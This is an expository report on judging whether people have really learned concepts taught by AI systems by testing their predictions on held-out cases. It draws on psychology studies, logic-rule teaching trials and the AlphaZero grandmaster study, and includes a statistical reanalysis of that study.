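# Testing AI-taught concepts by prediction on held-out cases

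## What the test is and the two claims it checks

An AI system that outperforms people at some task may rely on distinctions that people do not draw. If people could learn those distinctions, they would know more about the field and be better able to check the system's work. Researchers have tried this in chess, where four grandmasters studied concepts from the program AlphaZero, and in pathology, where doctors learned a feature of colon tumours that a model had picked out. One way to test whether such teaching worked is to see whether the learners can predict the answers to cases that were left out of the teaching.

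In this report, the *teacher* is the AI system whose concept people are trying to learn, or the procedure that extracts the concept from that system. The *learner* is the person who studies the concept. A *concept* is a distinction or rule that can be used to judge new cases. A *held-out case* is one that the learner did not see during the teaching and must predict.

### Why the learner's own report is not enough

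An explanation can make perfect sense to learners even if it is false or they have not grasped it. Asking them whether it made sense would be simpler than testing their predictions, but it would not reliably reveal either problem.

The best-known evidence on this comes from psychology and predates these AI systems. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how things work in far more detail than they do. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal account of four of them, answered a question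 that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. One such question was how to pick a cylinder lock, an example given by Mills and Keil (2004) in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation from two of the studies that put the effect at *d* = 0.49, about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. An AI's account of why a chess move is strong, or why a tumour is dangerous, seems much more like an explanation of a mechanism than a simple fact.

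These participants, though, were rating everyday knowledge, not something they had just been taught. There is also some dispute about why explaining lowers the ratings. In the three preregistered experiments of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. If one failed explanation lowers a person's confidence about everything, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how little that person knows about zippers. So having learners explain the concept back and then rate themselves would not be enough.

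*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a more closely related experiment, which varied how correct the explanations of an AI's decisions were and had participants predict those decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70 and 55 percent correctness, 40 and 37 percent still agreed, although participants' predictions were substantially worse. Answers to the five questions about understanding and satisfaction correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most), so the questionnaire measured something consistent, but mostly not the ability to predict the AI. Self-reports tracked accuracy when the explanations were fully correct and people predicted well, but stopped doing so when the explanations were bad, which is when a warning would be most useful.

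*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports a starker result for a system that judges whether sentences are positive or negative in tone. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates for individual words, people predicted its behaviour less well but rated it just as predictable as before. The researchers suspect the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants may have mistaken their own opinion of each sentence for knowledge of the system. This is only a hypothesis, but it should worry anyone who teaches experts, since experts have an opinion about almost every case.

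Explanations can also persuade people to accept things that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports how often people accepted a wrong answer from a language model (an AI system that produces text) under different kinds of explanation. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately and had read points for and against the model's answer, the false-trust rate was still 28.6 percent. The researchers recommend this two-sided format because it lowers the risk for lay users. A source's authority may make the problem worse, and an AI that beats every human at chess has a lot of authority as a teacher. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may have a stronger illusion of understanding when they overestimate what a source knows or mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

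### The steps of the test

Prediction on held-out cases judges a lesson by the learner's score instead of the learner's opinion of it. Suppose an AI system sorts photographs of a brown woodland mushroom into poisonous and harmless specimens. It sorts them by whether the gills fork before they reach the rim of the cap, a feature foragers have no word for. A research team wants to teach sixty foragers to sort the mushrooms the same way.

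1. *Measure a baseline.* The baseline is the learner's score before teaching. Each forager sorts 40 photographs and gets 21 right on average, about what guessing would give.
2. *Teach from some cases.* Thirty of the foragers study 30 new photographs, together with the system's verdict on each one and its explanation about forked gills.
3. *Withhold others.* Before the lesson the team set aside another 40 photographs, which no forager has seen.
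4. *Collect predictions.* Every forager sorts these 40 and commits to each answer before hearing anything about it.
5. *Mark the predictions against an answer key.* The answer key is the source of the correct answers. Here the team uses the system's own verdicts, as it did for the baseline.
6. *Compare with a control group.* A control group consists of learners who get other teaching or none. The remaining thirty foragers study the same 30 photographs with the same verdicts but without the explanation, and take the same tests.

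Suppose the foragers who heard the explanation now score 36 out of 40, a gain of 15, and the control group scores 27, a gain of 6. The control group improved only through practice and looking at labelled photographs, so the explanation accounts for about 9 of the first group's 15 points. Without a control group, someone might credit the explanation with all 15.

The test uses mushrooms that were not in the lesson because a forager could memorize the lesson's 30 verdicts and still be unable to judge a new mushroom. If one set of 40 photographs is harder than the other, the change in score will partly reflect that difference. The team can correct for this by giving half the foragers the sets in the opposite order, provided that neither set appears in the lesson.

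King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, explains the need for controls with the textbook example of a fertiliser. If the treated plants grow in one soil and the untreated plants in another, nobody can separate the effect of the fertiliser from the effect of the soil. He also describes a sham control, which separates the effect of an intervention from the effect of going through the procedure. For the foragers, a sham would be a lesson of the same length about an irrelevant feature, such as the thickness of the stem. The choice of control determines what the difference in scores measures. It measures the effect of the explanations if the control group sees verdicts without them, and the effect of the whole lesson, including an extra hour of looking at mushrooms, if the control group gets no lesson.

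### A real concept and an understood one

The team could instead have based the answer key on laboratory tests of the mushrooms for poison. A *teacher-scored test* uses the teacher's own verdicts as its answer key. An *outcome-scored test* uses what happened in the world, such as the laboratory result or a patient's survival. Both look the same to the person taking them, but they support different conclusions.

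One conclusion is that the concept tracks something real in the world, so that forked gills do go with poison. The other is that learners have understood the concept and look for what the teacher looks for. Either can be true without the other. A student of astrology can learn to read a horoscope exactly as the master does, even though the readings predict nothing. A weather model may track rain very well using a pattern that no forecaster manages to learn.

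The score of 36 out of 40 is good evidence that the foragers now sort mushrooms much as the system does, but it is not evidence that they can tell which ones are poisonous. Suppose the laboratory finds that the system is right on only 20 of the 40 photographs, no better than chance. A forager who disagrees with the system on four photographs gains or loses one correct answer each time, so gets between 16 and 24 right. The same forager would score 90 percent on the teacher-scored test, despite having learned a distinction that is useless for detecting poison.

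Suppose the team marks the predictions against the laboratory results, and the foragers who heard the explanation score 34 while the control group scores 22. Something in the explanation led them to a feature that correlates with poison, which is evidence that there is a real distinction to learn. It is weaker evidence that they learned the system's distinction. The forked gills in this batch may also be slightly pinker than the others, and the foragers, having heard that gills matter, may be judging by colour. Colour would then be a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the tested cases but is not what the concept is about.

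The division is a matter of emphasis, because the two answer keys can overlap. If the laboratory finds the system right on 38 of the 40 mushrooms, a forager who agrees with it on 36 must be right on at least 34. A high score on the teacher-scored test then supports both conclusions, but only because the laboratory has checked the system's answers. When forking, colour and poison all go together, foragers who go by colour also do well under both keys, and only mushrooms that break the link between forking and colour would reveal what they are doing.

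Checking that a concept is real does not strictly require a learner, since the team could have the laboratory check the system's verdicts directly. An outcome-scored test of the foragers also shows whether the part of the concept they learned still works when they apply it. Testing understanding does require learners, because understanding is a property of the learner.

### Two recent versions of the idea

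Researchers who study explanations of AI have long used a teacher-scored measure called *simulatability*, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. The participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* were doing this when they predicted the AI's decisions. The quality of the outputs doesn't affect the score, so someone who correctly predicts every output of a bad model, including its mistakes, gets full marks.

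*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure from outputs to concepts. The paper discusses conversations in which a language model forms a picture of what a person knows and uses it to help that person understand the model. Because nobody can directly inspect a person's understanding, the paper considers measurable proxies for it, including prediction.

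They write *x* for an input to the model, *y* for an output, and *f* for the function that gives the concept's verdict on the pair, *c* = *f*(*x*, *y*). For a machine concept, the model itself determines *f*. The learner sees a new *x*, and perhaps *y*, and guesses *ĉ*. The evaluator measures the learner's accuracy as the share of new examples on which *ĉ* matches *c*. In one of their examples, a model teaches the learner that it likes responses in flowery language, and the learner then has to classify new responses as the model would. In another, a model teaches a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes, and the learner has to say whether the concept applies in a new position.

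This teacher-scored test is fairly strict because the answer key is the model's actual verdict, not the model's description of it. Kim and colleagues point out that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. Without any deception, a model's explanation might cite a preference for flowery language when its verdicts actually depend on length. Learners who believed that explanation would do badly on held-out cases where flowery language and length would lead to different verdicts. Their low score would be informative, but it would not show whether the lesson or the learners were at fault.

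When nobody can obtain the model's verdict on a new case, Kim and colleagues use results instead, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, goes up. This makes the test more like an outcome-scored one and changes the conclusion it supports. A higher rating suggests that the player got something useful from the conversations, but without a control group we can't tell whether that was the concept or many hours of extra chess.

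King starts with the discoveries of AI scientists, machines that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their beliefs. He wants these machines to pass on what they find. He does not accept a fluent explanation as proof that they have done so, since language models can produce persuasive accounts that do not reflect the real basis of a conclusion. The strongest test, he writes, would be whether scientists who learn from the AI can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before, which makes their earlier abilities the baseline. King also adopts a criterion from the AI pioneer Donald Michie that in effect adds a control group: people must do better with the machine's hypothesis than they could by studying the data alone.

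When a prediction concerns an observation or an experiment, the actual result determines whether it is correct. A pass would therefore be evidence mainly that the discovery is real. It would also be stronger evidence of understanding than a pass on the mushroom test, because a scientist who designs a new experiment has to apply the idea in circumstances the lesson never covered, where a shortcut like gill colour is unlikely to work. But a scientist could pass without adopting the AI's own concept. One who found the AI's explanation half wrong and built a better theory from it could pass King's test and fail the one that Kim and colleagues propose.

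## Logical rules taught to novices

Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning in 1988, and King borrows the highest as a criterion for AI scientists. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the grades. A *weak* system predicts better as it gets more data. A *strong* system also puts what it has learned into symbols that a person can read. An *ultra-strong* system also teaches people what it has learned, well enough that they perform better than people who studied only the data.

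The step from strong to ultra-strong is large because a system can print a readable rule and still teach nobody anything. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the thirty years after Michie proposed it. They thought the main obstacle was the lack of a measure of whether people comprehend a rule.

### Comprehension as accuracy on new cases

Their teacher was a system for *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The programmer supplies background facts, some examples of a relation and some counterexamples. The system searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply all of the examples and none of the counterexamples. From a family tree that records only mothers and fathers, it can arrive at this:

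```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and", so X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Matilda and Ted were not among the example pairs, but the family tree records that Matilda is Alice's mother and Alice is Ted's mother. Both conditions hold with Alice as Z, so the answer is yes. For Matilda and Bob, who is Ted's child, the answer is no because no child of Matilda is a parent of Bob. The system has no words for these relations and would write something like `p` for "grandparent" and `p1` for "parent". It invents `p1` because that shortens the definition.

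Muggleton and colleagues define the *comprehensibility* of a rule as the mean accuracy with which a group of people can use it to classify randomly drawn new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. They took the idea from school reading tests. Comprehensibility depends on the readers as well as the rule, so a rule that is clear to logic students may score badly with other people. A machine meets Michie's criterion if people who study its rule classify new cases more accurately than people who study only the examples.

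In a first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the programming language of the rules, answered seven questions about each of four family rules. Students who could give a rule its everyday name did better. For the "ancestor" rule, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer the questions, or answering the questions may have helped them recognise it. Either way, a student who sees that `p` means "ancestor" can rely on a concept they already know. The students also saw the rule again when the questions began, which made the task easier than the definition requires.

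The second experiment tested Michie's criterion directly. The researchers disguised the grandparent rule as made-up chemistry, with "exothermic" as the relation to learn. A system called Metagol learned the rule from a few examples. The participants were 43 undergraduates who were new to the chemistry but had a good background in Prolog and logic. Twenty-two of them studied the examples and tried to work out the rule themselves. Of these, thirteen wrote down an answer, and one of the answers was correct.

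The researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the first test and 5.24 on a second test after seeing Metagol's rule. The remaining 21 students did an unrelated task instead of the first test, then saw the rule and averaged 4.33.

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 compares the same students on two tests, and they had spent longer with the material by the second. The students who skipped the first test give a cleaner comparison. They beat the data-only score by 2.57 points instead of 3.48, still a large gain from a twenty-minute session.

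The data-only average of 1.76 looks suspiciously low, though. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two given objects, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. Students were probably leaving questions blank or answering that they did not know, so some of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to answer.

### When a correct rule lowers scores

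Teaching people a correct rule can also make them worse at the task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), using a disguised version of noughts and crosses. They had first tried the ordinary game on undergraduates, German school pupils and online workers, with no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults already played too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. In the disguised version, the Island Game, players take turns claiming territories, of which there are nine across three islands. A player wins by holding all the territories on one island or three territories with the same resource.

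The program MIPlain learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. A player wins in one move by completing a line. To win in two, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of them. To win in three, the player makes a single pair that the opponent has to block, choosing one that allows the two-pair move next.

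Everyone first chose moves in 15 positions as a baseline. They then trained on nine questions and learned the correct move for each. One group also got explanations based on MIPlain's rules, which used words and pictures to show why one move was right and the other wrong. The control group saw similar positions and the correct moves, but no explanations. Both groups finished by choosing moves in the 15 baseline positions, rotated and flipped.

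The main analysis covered 58 online participants with mid-range baseline scores, 29 in each group. The group with explanations did better than the control group on two-move wins (*p* = 0.028) but not on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the two groups had similar scores before the lesson, but the scores of the group with explanations fell afterward (*p* = 0.005). An average over all three kinds of position could have hidden both the benefit and the harm. A second sample, of students in Bamberg, was too small to support a conclusion, since its performance analysis included only two people who learned alone and seven who received explanations.

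Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if the rule is short enough to learn and applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it.

They measure the difficulty of learning a rule by how many possible rules a learner would have to search through. In MIPlain's language, each clause follows one of four templates and has up to three slots, each filled by one of two terms. That makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities per clause, and 32⁴, or about a million, possible four-clause rules. The three-move rule has seven clauses, so it is one of about 34 billion. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online workers had trouble getting beyond two clauses of this rule, and the students had trouble getting beyond four. The researchers conclude that people learned only part of it. Knowing part of the rule can be worse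 than knowing none of it, since someone who remembers only that pairs are good may make the wrong pair and miss a win.

Mental workload is the total size of all the items that a person has to process while applying the rule. A nine-cell board alone counts as 10. The one-move rule saves no work, because it amounts to looking for a winning move, which people would do anyway. The two-move rule helps because counting pairs replaces a search through the opponent's replies. The three-move rule also saves work by this measure, so under the theory, the harm it does must come from its length.

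This account is plausible, but it has only three results to explain. The researchers also used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how long a rule people can handle, so the harm on three-move wins is not an independent test of that limit. The fall in scores is more certain than the reason for it, but the evidence for the fall comes from one small, selected sample.

### Two follow-ups without an overall benefit

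In their next two trials, the researchers found no overall gain in scores from the machine's explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. The items were pictures of fruit with hidden weights, which participants compared two at a time on a balance. The researchers varied whether people learned merging or sorting first, and whether they saw explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules. They recruited 124 online workers and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average.

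People who learned merging first sorted better (*p* = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the learned rule was no easier to apply than the basic method. Forgetting may also explain the effect of order, because everyone took the sorting test last, and people who practised sorting first had a lesson on merging before they were tested.

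The researchers also recorded which fruits people compared and matched each sequence of comparisons to known sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that looked like merge sort rose from 2.5 percent in training to 10 percent in the test. Among those who received explanations, it rose only from zero to 2.5 percent, and attempts that looked like quick sort increased the most. These numbers are small, but they show how a learner can improve without adopting the method the teacher intended.

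In earlier studies, experts wrote explanation templates by hand, which takes new work for every subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to turn learned logic programs into plain English and to rate the resulting explanations. The lesson was about finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the possible fault locations as evenly as possible. With eight possible locations, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields about 0.54. Each answer earned a score for the information that the chosen test would yield, relative to the best test available.

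After the lesson, participants chose tests for new circuits and for two subjects the lesson had not covered (blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list). The same strategy works in all three, so the trial also tested whether people could transfer it. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also got the machine-written explanations, and 42 got short explanations by experts. The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups in any subject (*p* = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists).

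The expert explanations did seem to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those in the control group (*d* = 1.08). The machine-written explanations gave this subgroup no advantage. But the subgroup analysis was exploratory, and one question is a rough measure of ability. For pipes and lists, an advantage appeared only after dividing participants further by reading time, and for pipes only on the harder questions. Someone would need to repeat the result in a new sample before relying on it.

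The language models' ratings did not indicate what people learned. The models rated the machine-written explanations above hand-written templates from the earlier studies, and gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers caught those errors and chose other explanations for the trial. The judges were o3-mini and the two models that wrote the explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models might judge or write better, but their ratings would still be opinions of the lesson, with the same weakness as a learner's own report.

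### The advantages and limits of a known rule

The data-only group is the best feature of these trials, because it prevents researchers from crediting the explanations with what people learn from examples and feedback. The study of AlphaZero's concepts with four chess grandmasters had no such group.

A written rule also lets a tester choose questions that expose misunderstandings. In the first family experiment, some students named the grandparent rule "grandfather". They could answer every question about grandfathers correctly and still have the wrong concept, but a question about a grandmother would reveal the mistake. Such questions are easy to find when the rule is three lines long, but much harder to find when the teacher is a neural network whose rule has never been written down.

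The answers in these trials were also known in advance. The made-up chemistry has no facts beyond the ones its designers gave it, and anyone can work out the winning moves in noughts and crosses. Because the machine's rules were correct, scoring people's answers against those rules would have given the same marks as scoring them against the actual outcomes. The trials can therefore show whether people learned to use a rule, but not whether they would notice if the machine were wrong.

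These trials taught only concepts that people already understood: grandparents, noughts and crosses, merge sort and the value of splitting the possibilities in half. The researchers could check the lessons because they knew the material, but they could not do this for a concept that only the machine has. Such a concept may also be much longer. Seven clauses about a nine-cell board were already too many for online workers in a session of about an hour. Experts with more time might manage more, but these trials did not test them.

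## AlphaZero's chess concepts and four grandmasters

Chess is a harder test than the logic trials because the strongest chess programs probably use ideas that no person has. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

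Players have learned from chess programs for decades, mostly by asking for the best move in a position. Some have also gone through AlphaZero's games and written down patterns, but the researchers believed that people mainly notice patterns that fit concepts they already have. The researchers wanted a method that starts from the program's internal workings and doesn't depend on a human knowing what to look for.

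### A concept as a direction in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a line of play.

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by a set of weights called the *concept vector*. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Researchers have found many human concepts in neural networks this way, which gives the assumption some support, but the method would miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

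The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates these versions is probably one that AlphaZero picked up late in training. For each position, the search provides the line that AlphaZero chose and other lines that it considered and rejected. If a concept motivates the choice, positions along the chosen line should score higher on it than positions along a rejected line. With one rejected line, the problem is:

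```
minimise     ‖v‖₁
subject to   v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)    for every t ≤ T
```

Here *v* is the concept vector for one layer of the network. The list *z*⁺(*t*) holds that layer's activations for the position *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻(*t*) holds those for the position *t* moves into the rejected line. The dot stands for the multiplying and adding described above, and *T* is the length of the lines. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small tends to make the vector "sparse", meaning that most weights are exactly zero, so the concept depends on only some of the activations. A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality as printed, so a working version must also require the chosen line to score higher than the rejected line by some margin.

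Suppose a layer has just three activations, which are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) favour the chosen line by 5 to 3, and the weights (0, 0, −1) also favour it, by −1 to −4. We can't tell from this comparison whether AlphaZero chose the line for having more of the second quantity or less of the third. Now add another rejected line, with activations (1, 6, 3). The weights (0, 1, 0) favour this rejected line by 6 to 5, while (0, 0, −1) still favour the chosen line, by −1 to −3.

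Schut and colleagues narrow their vectors in the same way. They add rejected lines that branch from the chosen line at later moves, up to five moves before its end, and require *v* to favour the chosen line over each of them. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

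The researchers looked for concepts in two late layers, where AlphaZero's games seem to contain something that human games lack. They chose these layers by running positions from both kinds of game through the network and counting how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. In layer 23, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The raw positions showed no such gap (728 against 730), so a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain it. The gap is suggestive, but the extra directions could be useful ideas or noise.

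### A rehearsal with a weaker AlphaZero

A vector that explains one choice may not explain any others. So before involving any grandmasters, the researchers checked whether another AI could learn each concept and use it in new positions. A *stand-in learner* is an AI model that takes the test in place of a human. Other studies use language models as stand-in learners.

The lesson consisted of *prototypes*, positions where the concept vector favours AlphaZero's chosen line over a rejected one. In one, White's queen and rooks threaten a weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook to keep the attack going. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. According to the researchers, this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

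The stand-in learner was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers measured how often a copy's preferred move matched that of the final AlphaZero:

```
overlap = (test positions where both prefer the same move) / (all test positions)
```

They used the latest copy with an overlap below 0.2. It played decent chess, but its moves differed from the teacher's on more than 80 percent of the concept's positions, so it presumably did not have the concept. They then split the prototypes at random into a training half and a held-out half. They adjusted the copy on the training half to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's, then measured the overlap again on the held-out half.

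Any training from a much stronger program might improve a weak one, so the researchers also trained control copies on random positions from AlphaZero's own games. In the examples they show, the copies trained on prototypes improved much more on the concept's held-out positions than the control copies did. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the prototype-trained copies to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

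The copies that studied prototypes also did better than the control copies on random positions. If the prototypes taught only one idea, they should have helped mainly where that idea applies. They seem to be good chess lessons in general, perhaps because they come from positions that are difficult even for strong versions of AlphaZero. Some of the improvement on the concept's own positions may therefore reflect general improvement in chess.

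This selection removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. The survivors then had to pass a filter for novelty, which compares how well human games and AlphaZero's games can account for a concept vector:

```
novelty =  min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢ uᵢ(human)‖²
         − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢ uᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²
```

The vectors *u*ᵢ(human) are *k* basic directions that the researchers computed from the activations for human games, and *u*ᵢ(AlphaZero) are *k* directions from AlphaZero's games. The weights β and γ bring each combination of directions as close as possible to *v*, and each line of the formula is the squared error that remains. A positive result means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than the human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed a further 27.1 percent. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000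 candidates passed both filters.

I would not read "novel" here as "unknown to grandmasters".

The filter compares games, so it may miss ideas that players understand but that rarely come up in their games. It also measures human games through AlphaZero's network, which may not represent everything a grandmaster sees in a position. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

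### Teaching the grandmasters

The human study had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four chess puzzles for each of three or four concepts, to establish a baseline. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last phase.

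Nobody explained the concepts in words or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. The researchers chose this format partly because chess coaches often teach with themed puzzles, and partly because a written explanation could be wrong. The preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), gives time budgets of two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. For a grandmaster with twelve puzzles, that averages ten minutes per puzzle in each of the two tests and five minutes to study each solution.

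All four grandmasters scored higher after the lesson:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| Total | 13/52 | 24/51 |

The fourth row has a small discrepancy over whether the player's final score is out of 15 or 16 puzzles. The published article's gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's figure of 44 percent both fit a score of 7 out of 16. A score of 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. The difference of one puzzle hardly affects the overall result.

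Each grandmaster studied different concepts, 13 in all, because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

On one of the eight, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues show two of the puzzles that this player missed before the lesson. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. White would be lost if Black's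 pawn were not on h6.

The second puzzle also starts with a quiet move, queen to d2. Five moves later White sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, although this exposes White's own king. The grandmaster called that pawn push "not natural". The researchers say that in both puzzles White improves the position of a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice for the long term, but that this description may not fully capture the concept. They also found that the concept is connected to two concepts with human names, controlling space and recapturing pieces.

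Two out of four is weak evidence for this concept on its own. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and had a 25 percent chance of solving any puzzle, the rate before the lesson, a player would go from zero to at least two correct about 8 percent of the time. With 13 concepts, this would happen about once by chance.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 in one puzzle but missed its pawn move to a4 in another. These moves are on opposite sides of the board, and it isn't obvious what idea they share. The grandmaster may have missed the idea, the second puzzle may have been harder, or the vector may not correspond to a single idea. Unlike the logic trials, this study has no written rule that could settle which explanation is right.

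### How strong the result is

Taken together, the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. The puzzles came in groups that shared a concept and a player, and someone who sees the idea behind one puzzle is more likely to solve the next, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 2 percent of the time.

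Counting concepts instead of puzzles avoids part of this problem. If the lesson had no effect and every puzzle were equally hard, between four and five of the 13 concepts would go up on average and as many would go down. In fact, eight went up and two went down. A sign test leaves out the three ties and treats the other ten concepts as tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses would come out at least as lopsided as eight to two about 11 percent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.11). The sign test is weak because it ignores the size of the changes, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the method of counting.

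The result also depends heavily on Grandmaster 1, who accounts for five of the eleven extra puzzles solved. The other three grandmasters went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, which gives *z* ≈ 1.5 even assuming the puzzles are independent.

Schut and colleagues report much stronger evidence, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. This standard error looks too small. An average of 0.85 over 13 concepts means a total gain of 11 puzzles, and scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Scores change by whole puzzles, so the changes are least spread out if five concepts rise by two, three rise by one and two fall by one. The standard deviation of those changes is 1.14, and dividing it by the square root of 13 gives a standard error of 0.32. Any other pattern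 with the same counts and total gives a larger standard error.

Using the four grandmasters as the units instead of the 13 concepts gives about 0.30, so that does not explain the 0.12 figure either. The researchers may have calculated it on some other basis, but the article's main text does not define one. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be statistically significant by the usual standard. Small studies often produce results like this, and larger ones sometimes fail to repeat them. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

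### The missing control group

Even if the rise in scores is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. Unlike the machine learners, the grandmasters had no control group. They may have got used to the format, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Random assignment makes the two sets equally hard on average, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one very hard puzzle can make a large difference. No two grandmasters studied the same concept, so we can't compare their scores to find out which puzzles were hard.

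A subtler possibility, which Schut and colleagues raise, is that the lesson primed the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. After an hour of watching AlphaZero retreat its queen and give away pawns, a player might become more willing to consider strange moves. The researchers think elite players are less prone to this because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles before the lesson, so they had plenty of room to become more adventurous. In the machine rehearsal, studying prototypes improved the learners' performance on random positions as well, which is another reason to take the possibility seriously.

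The grandmasters could have served as their own controls. Each could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for two concepts and then taken the final test on four. If scores rose equally on the concepts they had not studied, the cause would be practice, priming or easier puzzles. Another useful control would have been to show grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as the researchers did with the machine learners.

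The choice of test puzzles made priming harder to detect. Every puzzle was a prototype, so the concept always applied, and players never had to recognise a position where it would lead to a bad move. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how to include such positions. They test language models' explanations of chess moves. Each explanation is a short computer program that checks whether a position has some feature. A good feature should be present after the better of two moves and absent after the worse one. It should also be absent in "nearby negatives", which look much like the good positions but occur when the player follows the better move with a mistake that loses the advantage.

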